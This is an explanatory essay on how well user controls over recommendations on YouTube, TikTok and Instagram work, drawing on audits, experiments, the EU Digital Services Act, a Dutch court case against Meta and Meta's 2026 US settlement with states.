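YouTube users can reject a video in four ways. They can choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from a menu beside a recommendation, press "Dislike" while watching, or remove the video from their watch history. Researchers at Mozilla, the non-profit organization behind the Firefox browser, tested all four with real users in *Does this button work?* (2022).

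More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback. In another, the button sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended anyway.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, measured the effect by pairing each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and the researchers used these judgements to train a model to assess the rest of the data, which covered more than 500 million videos.

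In the placebo group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad recommendations. The figure is low because most of YouTube's recommendations are unrelated to any one rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. If those percentages hold for all the data, 1,000 recommendations after a rejection would include about 23 bad ones with no feedback, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel".

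Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls with automated accounts. In August 2022, about 140 accounts each watched 40 videos on one subject: the political left, the political right, the alt-right or opposition to religion. That subject then filled part of the account's homepage; for the political left, its share of the top ten recommendations rose from 6% to 28%. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times, such as looking for a homepage video on the subject and clicking "Not interested".

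The "Not interested" button reduced the subject's share of the homepage by an average of 88%. When accounts only refreshed the page, the share rose by an average of 32%. Each average covers only 20 accounts, five for each subject, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reduction from using the button was still statistically significant for all four subjects.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults about the controls and weighted the answers to represent adult YouTube users in the United States. The last two columns of the table come from this survey.

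| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (real users) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (automated accounts) | People who knew of it | Effectiveness rating by people who had used it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |

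The best-known control, "Dislike", was among the weakest in both audits, and users gave it the lowest rating.

### Why the audits disagree

"Not interested" was the least effective control for real users and the most effective for automated accounts. One likely reason is that the automated accounts repeatedly rejected the same subject and stopped watching it, while real people rejected whatever annoyed them and some may have kept watching similar videos. YouTube does not publish how its system uses the button. In a ranking formula like X's, a single tap would only raise the predicted probability that the user will reject similar posts, so many taps on one subject should do more than one tap on each of many subjects.

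The automated accounts also had very little viewing history. Forty rejections probably have more effect on an account that has watched forty videos than on that of a long-standing user who has watched thousands.

The effect of the controls also depends on where the recommendations appear. The 88% applies only to the homepage. In the list beside the current video, none of the actions Liu and colleagues tried had a significant effect. Mozilla combined results from both places and also found the controls less effective beside a video, where YouTube already has data on what the person is watching.

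The 88% reduction compares the same automated accounts before and after, while the figures for real users compare them with a placebo group. This difference explains none of the gap, because comparing the automated accounts that clicked "Not interested" with those that only refreshed the homepage gives a reduction of 90%. The subject ended up filling an average of 3.5% of the homepage for the first group and 34% for the second.

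The results for "Don't recommend channel" are harder to reconcile. For the automated accounts, it removed nearly every video from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same subject still filled 16–24% of the homepage. For real users, it worked better than any other control, even against similar videos from other channels. Mozilla suggests that people who saw less of a channel may also have clicked on fewer videos of that kind, which would have gradually changed YouTube's estimate of their interests. This would fit both audits, because the automated accounts using this button watched no videos while rejecting channels.

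*The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the criticism, saying the method did not account for how its controls work. The objection is partly fair for "Don't recommend channel", which promises only to remove a channel, while the study counted similar videos from other channels as failures. The button did better by that narrower standard, as the rejected channel made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the placebo group. The share should have been zero, although a few people may have gone back to the channel themselves. The objection is less convincing for "Not interested", since someone who rejects war footage presumably doesn't want more of it from a different channel.

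Mozilla concluded that YouTube "is not really that interested in hearing what its users really want". The automated accounts are evidence against such a general claim, because the same button could almost clear a subject from their homepages. The button seems to work well when someone clicks it persistently but barely at all when they click it occasionally. YouTube could give each click more weight, but it would first have to know whether the user was rejecting one video, its maker or the whole subject, which it could find out by asking a short follow-up question.

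### How long a rejection lasts on TikTok

TikTok bases its recommendations mainly on what people watch, and has told users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". It also has a "Not Interested" button, which users can find by pressing and holding a video or opening the "Share" menu. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether using this button can override the effect of a person's watch history on their recommendations.

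They recorded an account's viewing history and replayed it to TikTok from new accounts, without watching the videos again. This gave several accounts the same history, so any large difference between their later feeds had to come from what each one did next. In a test with accounts that had watched cooking videos, the share of cooking in the next 200 videos depended on how the account responded to them:

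- 30.5% if it kept watching them
- 16% if it skipped them
- 4.75% if it watched them and then marked them "Not Interested"

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share on accounts that had never shown interest in cooking. A platform that relies on behaviour can still put a stated preference first. TikTok evidently gave the rejections more weight than the viewing, since the accounts that rejected cooking videos had watched each one before doing so.

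Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs. In a final stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the subject and started watching it again. These accounts were then shown more of it than accounts that continued as before in eleven of the fifteen runs after skipping and in five after "Not Interested".

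TikTok may have good reason to show the videos again. An account that watches every cooking video it sees has completely changed its behaviour, and a person who did the same might have developed a new interest in cooking. But someone who rejected betting videos to stop gambling might watch a few in a weak moment. TikTok cannot tell these people apart by what they watch. It could ask them, or keep a rejection in force until the user withdrew it. TikTok's keyword filters, which this audit did not test, are closer to the second option.

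Simulated accounts have their own weaknesses as evidence. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran an earlier audit after three years and got substantially different results. Data obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok's system may ignore some likes and follows from automated accounts, so audits could underestimate the effect of real users' actions. The two YouTube audits are about four years old, and YouTube's controls may work differently now.

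Users' opinions of the controls are mixed. According to DataEthics, 39.3% of the people surveyed for the Mozilla study felt that YouTube's controls made no difference. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a control can have a statistically clear effect and still do less than people expected. Someone with three unwanted videos among the ten on their homepage would notice if 88% of such videos disappeared, but probably not if 11% did. These opinions are about whether the controls worked, so they don't show whether people liked their feeds better afterwards.

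### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

The buttons on YouTube and TikTok only help after the platform has shown something unwanted. Simply Secure, a design group that worked with Mozilla, criticized YouTube's controls for this and found that some pages YouTube directed people to, including its settings page, did nothing. Instagram now has a feature that lets people say in advance what they want.

The feature is called "Your Algorithm". According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), it began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025. Instagram extended it to Explore, the page for discovering new posts, in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. It is available worldwide in English.

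Users open Instagram's topic controls by tapping an icon of two lines with hearts. They see an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred, and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. The controls cover three parts of the app, and a change made in one applies to all three. When Instagram recommends a post because of a listed interest, it adds a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to see more or to change the preference. The label gives users some way to check whether a request has had an effect, which YouTube's "Not interested" button does not.

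Instagram's feature for personalizing its algorithm covers only topics so far. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reports that users cannot ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. This may change, since The Verge (2026) reports that Instagram is working on letting users request people, moods and types of content.

The gap is hard to explain as a technical problem, since Instagram has a record of everyone each person follows. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has acknowledged that following people used to be a meaningful way for users to shape their experience, but that as recommendations took over the main feed, "that tool quietly stopped working" (Social Media Today).

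Instagram does have reasons to be cautious, because its tests of feeds limited to followed accounts went badly and there are too few new posts from friends. But showing people more posts from accounts they follow is a milder change than showing them nothing else. An optional setting would also affect only the people who chose it, and they may like it more than the average person in a test. Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that American teenagers can now opt out of Instagram's algorithm altogether, but only because of a legal settlement.

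Instagram has since tested ways to make "Your Algorithm" easier to find. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, describes a version that opens when the user drags the home screen down, and another that would put topic controls between Reels. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas "might not work".

In its announcements, Instagram doesn't say how many people use the feature, how much their feeds change or whether they are more satisfied. Independent researchers do not seem to have audited it yet. The labels can't show whether the feature changes what people see, because a post marked "From Running" might have appeared anyway. A better test would be to give two accounts the same history, as in the TikTok audit, remove running from one account's list and count the running posts that each then received. Researchers would also need a survey to find out whether people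 preferred the result.

### Controls over advertisements

Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out that users cannot use these settings to ask for fewer advertisements. An earlier Instagram tool, which resets a person's recommendations, does not change how the company serves advertisements, according to Fortune (2024).

Advertising controls usually let people hide a particular advertisement or ask for fewer on a certain topic. Neither option necessarily reduces the number of advertisements they see, because the runner-up in the auction can replace a hidden advertisement, just as it can replace a scam the platform removes. The platform may even earn more if hiding the advertisement shows that the user was never going to buy from that advertiser. Platforms therefore have a reason to let people correct bad targeting. The Facebook experiment suggests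 another reason, since people spent less time on the site when their advertisements were poorly matched.

Even so, choosing topics may have little effect on what people see. Someone who asks for fewer dieting advertisements might still get one from a gym because the gym is targeting people of that age, or people who resemble its customers. Kaplan and colleagues say that Facebook has historically made it hard for people to change the interests it infers about them. They cite work by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, whose 2021 case study concluded that Facebook did not give users real control over disturbing advertisements. They also cite a 2022 study by Gak, Olojo and Salehi of weight-loss advertisements that kept reaching people with a history of disordered eating.

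In such cases, failure can do serious harm. But studies of people with a particular problem cannot show how often the controls fail for everyone else. An experiment with a placebo button, like the one run on YouTube, could measure how much hiding an advertisement reduces exposure to similar ones.

Platforms need to know something about a person to match advertisements to their wishes, but not to show them fewer advertisements. Not offering a setting for fewer advertisements is therefore a choice, though an unsurprising one for a company that earns its money from them.

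### Whether people recognize a better algorithm

Some proposals would let people choose between whole recommendation algorithms instead of adjusting one. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds. But this choice protects people only if they can tell which algorithm serves them better.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in an online experiment in which 284 people in the United States chose between lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Lotteries are useful because a researcher who knows how someone feels about risk can calculate what each lottery is worth to that person. So Schleef first asked each participant for the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing.

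In each round, an algorithm selected and ranked ten lotteries out of twenty. One algorithm ranked them by their value to the participant. The other also served an imaginary platform that had to pay the prizes:

score = value to the participant − expected cost to the platform

Both terms range from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. Suppose two lotteries are each worth $4 to a cautious person, but the safer one pays $4.20 on average and the riskier one pays $5. The first algorithm ranks them equally, while the second ranks the safer one higher because it costs the platform 80 cents less on average.

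Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. They saw only the names "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and had to learn from experience which was better. They then received $1, which they could keep or spend on raising their chance of getting a particular algorithm for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point above 50% cost 2 cents, so certainty cost the whole dollar.

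The biased algorithm led people to worse choices. The lotteries they picked paid 70 cents less on average, and were worth 57 cents less to them after adjusting for their attitude to risk. They also adapted to the biased algorithm, taking its top recommendation 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the algorithm that served only them. They spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm.

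On average, participants were willing to pay 14 cents for the better algorithm, enough to raise their chance of getting it from 50% to 57%. But people who gained more from it did not pay significantly more. Participants' gains, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid. Schleef concludes that offering consumers a choice may not be enough to protect them, although platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations.

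The prices weaken this test. Paying the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points. If that algorithm improves a choice by 57 cents, the extra chance is worth about 29 cents. Schleef calculated that the monetary gain did not justify paying anything, whatever a participant's attitude to risk. A participant who understood this would have paid nothing, and so would also have seemed insensitive to the algorithm's value. The experiment shows that many people misjudged a small benefit, but they might respond better to a large one.

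Schleef designed the lotteries to resemble a choice between similar products with different spreads of customer ratings. Posts in a social feed don't come with prizes and odds, and a user may not regret an evening of scrolling until the next day. But people use the same feed for years, so they have much longer than twenty rounds to judge it. We can't use the 14 cents to estimate what anyone would pay for a better feed.

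### Why many people leave the controls alone

Social Media Today predicts that people will not use "Your Algorithm" and suggests that Meta is counting on that. It argues that people like the idea of control but really want an app that works out their interests without being told. If so, more settings would do little to reduce the mismatch.

The alternative explanation is that people would use controls that were easier to find and had more effect. Liu and colleagues' survey supports the point about controls being hard to find. About 44% of people didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. Fewer people knew about "Don't recommend channel", but 81% of those who did and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. These results are hard to reconcile with a general lack of interest, although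 they don't show that people used the buttons often.

Mozilla tested whether people would use a control more if it were more convenient. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. People without the new button gave 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and people with it gave 80. A few very active users made these averages unreliable. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rate was 23 without the button and 50 with it, a statistically significant difference. They did not watch fewer videos as a result. The participants had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, so they were probably keener than most, and some may have pressed the button because it was new. Still, feedback roughly doubled when it took fewer clicks, which suggests that participants wanted some control.

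Ignoring a weak control can also be sensible, and someone who gives up on "Not interested" may want a better feed as much as anyone. Suppose, with invented times, that rejecting a video takes four seconds and an unwanted recommendation wastes one. Among real users, clicking "Not interested" prevents about 2.5 bad recommendations in the next 1,000, so the click would take about 1,600 recommendations to save as much time as it took. For "Don't recommend channel", the number is about 400.

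People who never touch a setting may be happy with their feed, unaware of the setting, or convinced that it does nothing. A platform that treats low use as proof that people are content is therefore repeating the mistake of assuming that people's behavior shows what they want.

Convenience is still part of the explanation. Even with a one-click button, people gave no feedback on most of the videos they watched. People can want a better feed without wanting to manage it. Bluesky partly avoids this problem by letting one person build a feed that many others can subscribe to, so a small number of builders would not mean that few people wanted the choice.

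Platforms could reduce the work for users by asking at the right moment, giving each answer more weight and remembering it for longer. Some of this requires a better understanding of what a click means, but moving an effective button out of a menu does not. A visible button takes up space on a small screen and people may press it by accident, but a platform can measure both drawbacks in an ordinary test.

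## What happened when law required a choice

When a platform lacks a setting, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it was hard to build or managers did not want people to use it. A law that requires the setting can help distinguish the two explanations. If the company then supplies it within a few months, technical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle.

Following feeds suit this test because platforms already know how to make them. In *Two New Ways to Control Your Instagram Feed* (2022), Mosseri announced that Instagram users could see posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. But the ranked feed remained the default, and Instagram said people had a better experience with it, according to MacRumors' *Instagram Reintroduces Chronological Feed Option* (2022). The Next Web reported that users had to select the chronological feed each time. Much of the legal argument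 since then has been about whether Meta must let people keep it selected.

### What European law requires

*User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the two main articles on users' control over recommender systems in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what people see and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to choose between them at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible.

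Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. Amazon challenged this article in court.

Any feed without profiling meets the requirement, whether or not it shows what the user wants. A platform could offer the newest posts from followed accounts, or a list of popular videos such as the one TikTok announced for its European users in 2023. A ranking that used survey answers to predict which posts each person would be glad to have seen would not qualify, because it would still involve profiling. People who switch to an unprofiled feed escape a ranking objective they may dislike, but they also lose the benefit of whatever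 the platform had correctly learned about them.

European guidelines on protecting minors come closer to addressing what users want. They recommend that platforms give priority to explicit signals, such as surveys, reports and topics that users have chosen. According to Fabbri, they also encourage platforms to nudge minors to search for something new after a certain amount of interaction with recommendations.

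### What the platforms offered

Fabbri read the audit and risk reports for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and checked them against the apps to assess how the three platforms had responded to the DSA. He concludes that all three tended towards minimal compliance.

Instagram's documents described ten recommender systems, 442 signals that influence them and 55 control options. Users could turn off personalization and see the newest posts first. Most of the other options were ordinary actions, such as saving or hiding a post or unfollowing an account. Fabbri argues that these actions do not let users decide directly what kinds of content get priority. Stronger options, such as a setting for less political content, applied only to posts from accounts the user did not follow. Instagram had left the political setting out of the document that should have listed it. A later feature, "Your Algorithm",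 has given users more direct control over topics.

TikTok listed 170 signals and 22 control options. These counts are a poor measure of how much control users have, because one effective setting can do more than dozens of weak ones.

The DSA also requires independent audits. The accounting firm EY found that Instagram complied with both articles, while another firm, KPMG, found that TikTok fell short on Article 38 and parts of Article 27. These results do not show that Instagram gave its users more control, because KPMG defined an option strictly. It required a tool that people use "over and above a user interaction", so liking or skipping a video did not count. It also excluded filters that only remove some content, the separate feed without profiling, and general settings such as language. Many of Instagram's 55 options would probably have failed the same test.

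Auditors also differed in what they checked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that EY examined YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options. In nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY said it had inspected the service and found a control that users could reach directly and easily. The YouTube check is better evidence because a control can be easy to find and still have little effect, as Mozilla found with "Not interested". A Dutch court later disagreed with EY about how easy Meta's control was to find.

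The European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, had not published an official interpretation of the rule on accessible controls when Fabbri wrote. He doubts that pressure from the American government is the whole reason, because the Commission had already imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under another law. He thinks regulators may also lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules.

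### The Dutch case against Meta

In 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. As Fabbri describes the case, the group argued that the option was hard to find and that users could not set it permanently. The ranked feed came back whenever a user reopened the app or moved between sections such as the home page and Reels. Choosing the chronological home page also took people to a different interface that lacked some essential functions.

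Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day and always wanted the newest posts would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Article 27 does not explicitly say that a choice must last, but the judges reasoned that people who move to another part of an app are not deciding to bring back the ranked feed. They found that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and broke Article 25, which prohibits manipulative design. They ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and to make the option easy to reach on the parts of Facebook and Instagram where it was not.

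The court already had a model for the second change, because users could tap "For you" or "Latest" in the comments on both apps. Meta had therefore solved this design problem in one part of its apps but not in others.

With national elections due on 29 October, the court gave Meta two weeks to comply. Meta replied that the matter was for the Commission and European regulators, and that any order should apply only until the elections. It also said that the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that, if the court had accepted both of these last two arguments, Meta would never have complied, because the order would have expired long before the changes were ready.

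Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline. That was about 14 weeks after the ruling, roughly half the minimum time it had said it needed. About 4% of users were to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed bugs and other technical problems. The original two-week deadline may well have been too short, but the work was evidently much easier than Meta had told the court.

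Meta appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew most of its objections and contested only procedural points, mainly whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty for disobeying it to €10 million. The lasting choice remains in place for Dutch users. Because Meta had dropped its other objections, the appeal did not seriously test the lower court's reading of the DSA. Courts in other EU countries may refer to the ruling but do not have to follow it.

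### Advertisements that use less personal data

The DSA requires less for advertisements than for feeds. Platforms must tell users the main parameters used to target an advertisement at them and, where applicable, how to change those parameters. The main dispute over Meta's advertisements arose under a different European law, the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital companies.

In November 2023, Meta began asking European users either to accept personalized ads or to pay for a version without ads. A year later it added a free version with "less personalized ads", chosen mainly from what the person was looking at during that visit and a few details such as age, gender and location. Some of these ads could not be skipped for several seconds. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the original choice. In December the Commission announced that, from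 January 2026, Meta would let European users choose between full personalization and sharing less data for more limited personalization.

Meta could build such an option, since it offered one a year after the dispute began. The option helps people who object to the use of their personal data, but not those who dislike the number of advertisements. People who choose it may also see advertisements that suit them less well. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, showing people advertisements chosen for someone else eventually led them to spend less time on the site, though that was a more drastic change than Meta's. Still, someone might reasonably accept worse advertisements in return for privacy.

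### The American settlement

On 18 August 2026, Meta went on trial in Oakland against California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The four states belonged to a larger group that accused the company of designing apps it knew were dangerous for young people and lying about the danger. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, who, according to Meta (2026), represent 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

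ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the settlement left out only Florida and New Mexico and needed court approval. New Mexico had already won a separate case, in which a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore establishes what Meta agreed to do, but not whether the allegations were true.

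Some reports put the maximum cost at about $17 billion and others at about $18 billion. The higher figure includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The lower figures in the table come from The News International's *What's changing on Instagram, Facebook for teens after Meta's $17B settlement?* (2026) and the higher ones from Meta.

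| | Multistate settlement | Including Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12.1 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Depends on Meta's rivals | $5.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | $18.0 billion |

Meta will make the payments over ten years. The guaranteed part averages about $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2024 revenue.

Meta says the states will receive the rest of its payment only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a block at night and age checks for teenagers. Each company must also pay an amount that matches the conditional sum, and half of Meta's remaining payment depends on each company. Bansal and Hendrix, who quote the settlement, include Snap among the rivals that would have to accept "substantively equivalent obligations".

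If its rivals join, Meta must also tighten its own limits. Its daily limit starts at two hours for Facebook and Instagram together and would become one hour for each app. This would halve the time available to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but would not affect one who splits two hours equally between the apps. The nighttime block would grow from six hours to nine, running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's commitment to both limits would last ten years instead of five.

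Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The evidence from outages and India's TikTok ban makes this plausible, and such switching would give Meta a commercial reason to want the same rules for all apps. Shared limits could also help with the collective trap described earlier, because teenagers miss less when their friends are offline too.

The settlement also requires Meta to hide like counts by default and mute most notifications during school hours. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay, and Meta must show them a reminder after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Apart from age checks, these changes require little new technology, and none requires Meta to predict what a particular teenager wants. AusSMC's *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* quotes a researcher who complains that time limits, muted notifications and hidden likes leave the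 engagement-maximizing system unchanged.

An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but according to Bansal and Hendrix the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

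According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), courts can enforce Meta's settlement, but it gives private individuals no new right to sue over violations. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims against the company.

The public will see summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. If so, outsiders could learn whether Meta complied but not see enough data to judge whether teenagers benefited. Meta must also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which may help answer that question.

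### Who can set the new following feed

In August, Meta said teenagers would be able to make a feed without personalized recommendations their default. Meta would remind them of the option from time to time, and parents could require it. The version Instagram introduced in December gives teenagers less control than Meta had described.

The first protections arrive in December 2026 and more will follow in 2027, according to Instagram's Help Center, quoted in Hutchinson's (2026) *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can open a home page or Reels feed that contains only accounts they follow, with the newest posts first. Bell first reported that they could also make this feed their default. According to her corrected text of 4 December, reproduced in Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed*, only a supervising parent or guardian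 can do so. The change is reaching teenagers in "most" states. Even those whose parents choose the following feed can still open the recommended one.

The new default depends on parental supervision, so a teenager without a supervising parent gains little. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) had already told teenagers that they could switch to a following feed. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) says supervision more than doubled among American teenagers on Instagram in a year, but gives no starting figure. If 2% of teenagers had supervised accounts before, doubling the number would still leave 96% without one.

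American adults cannot make the following feed their default. The settlement covers only minors, and Meta has long resisted allowing it for everyone else. Besides the falling use and satisfaction described earlier, Mosseri said in 2024 that some people in the tests had been happy with the feed and others had forgotten they were in it. He also said that their friends received fewer likes, comments and messages, and so began to use Instagram less.

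Average results matter less when people choose the feed for themselves, and Instagram could occasionally remind them that they are using it. A more serious objection is that one person's choice could make the app less lively for their friends. That would also hurt Instagram, but the students who would have paid for everyone to leave the app might not see less use as a loss.

Meta already remembers this choice for adults in the Netherlands and has built a default following feed for American teenagers. Extending one of these systems to American adults would take some work, but far less than inventing a new way to rank posts, so engineering does not explain Meta's refusal. But a feed this simple proves little about Meta's abilities, because a company could build a perfect one without being able to tell which of two posts a user would rather see.

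### What people choose when they have a choice

The Next Web calls adoption of the unprofiled feeds in Europe "modest" but gives no figure, and says the industry regards it as proof of a lack of interest. But people may not know about the option, as with YouTube's buttons, and they may also be unable to keep it on.

Suppose 30% of users preferred a chronological feed but had to select it on every visit, and each of them did so one time in ten. They would use it on only 3% of all visits. A company that judged demand by that figure alone would underestimate it by a factor of ten.

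Mosseri says engagement can fall by half when people switch. The Next Web also argues that, if so, the low European figures look more like a sign of how well platforms have hidden the option, but this does not follow, because a drop in engagement among people who switch does not show how many others would switch if they knew they could. Engagement might fall because people finally have a feed they can put down, or because they find the new feed dull.

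Defaults distort the figures in the opposite direction. Very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminders when they had to turn them on, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. Instagram later turned the reminders on for teenagers automatically, which must have increased the number who received them without changing what anyone wanted. If many American parents set the following feed as a default, the number of teenagers using it will mostly reflect what the parents want.

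The Australian Government's *My feed, My Way* describes a draft law, published in September 2026, that would require platforms to send new and existing users over 16 a notification asking whether they want their default feed to show personalized recommendations or accounts they follow. Breaking the wider law could bring penalties of up to A$109.2 million. Because platforms would have to ask all these users, the answers would be much better evidence of demand than the number of people who find a setting on their own.

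The answers would still depend on how good the two feeds were. Mosseri told Australian journalists that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". That can easily happen. If someone follows 20 friends who each post once a week and ten brands that each post five times a day, friends supply 20 of the week's 370 posts, or about one in 18.

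But this is a weakness of showing every post in chronological order, and a platform can correct it without profiling anyone. If the feed showed at most one post a day from each account, the ten brands would supply 70 posts a week and friends more than a fifth of the total. A platform could also let people put friends and businesses in separate lists. Instagram's Favorites feed, which holds up to 50 chosen accounts, already works similarly.

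A law that requires only an alternative gives platforms little reason to make such improvements. A platform can comply by offering a feed that few people enjoy, then cite low use or low satisfaction as evidence for its own ranking. The missing functions in the Dutch case show how much the design of the alternative matters. Experts quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* welcome a clear choice for Australians but worry that it may amount to an on-off switch with uncertain benefits.

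Choosing a feed also doesn't guarantee that people will be better off with it. In the American election trial, people with a chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content, but they had not chosen that feed, so the trial cannot show how it would suit people who had. Regulators could find out by asking a random sample of Australians, some months after they chose, whether they were satisfied with what they saw and with the time they had spent. Regulators would also need to compare the answers with those of similar people whom the platform had not yet asked to choose, because people who choose a following feed may have been less happy with Instagram to begin with.
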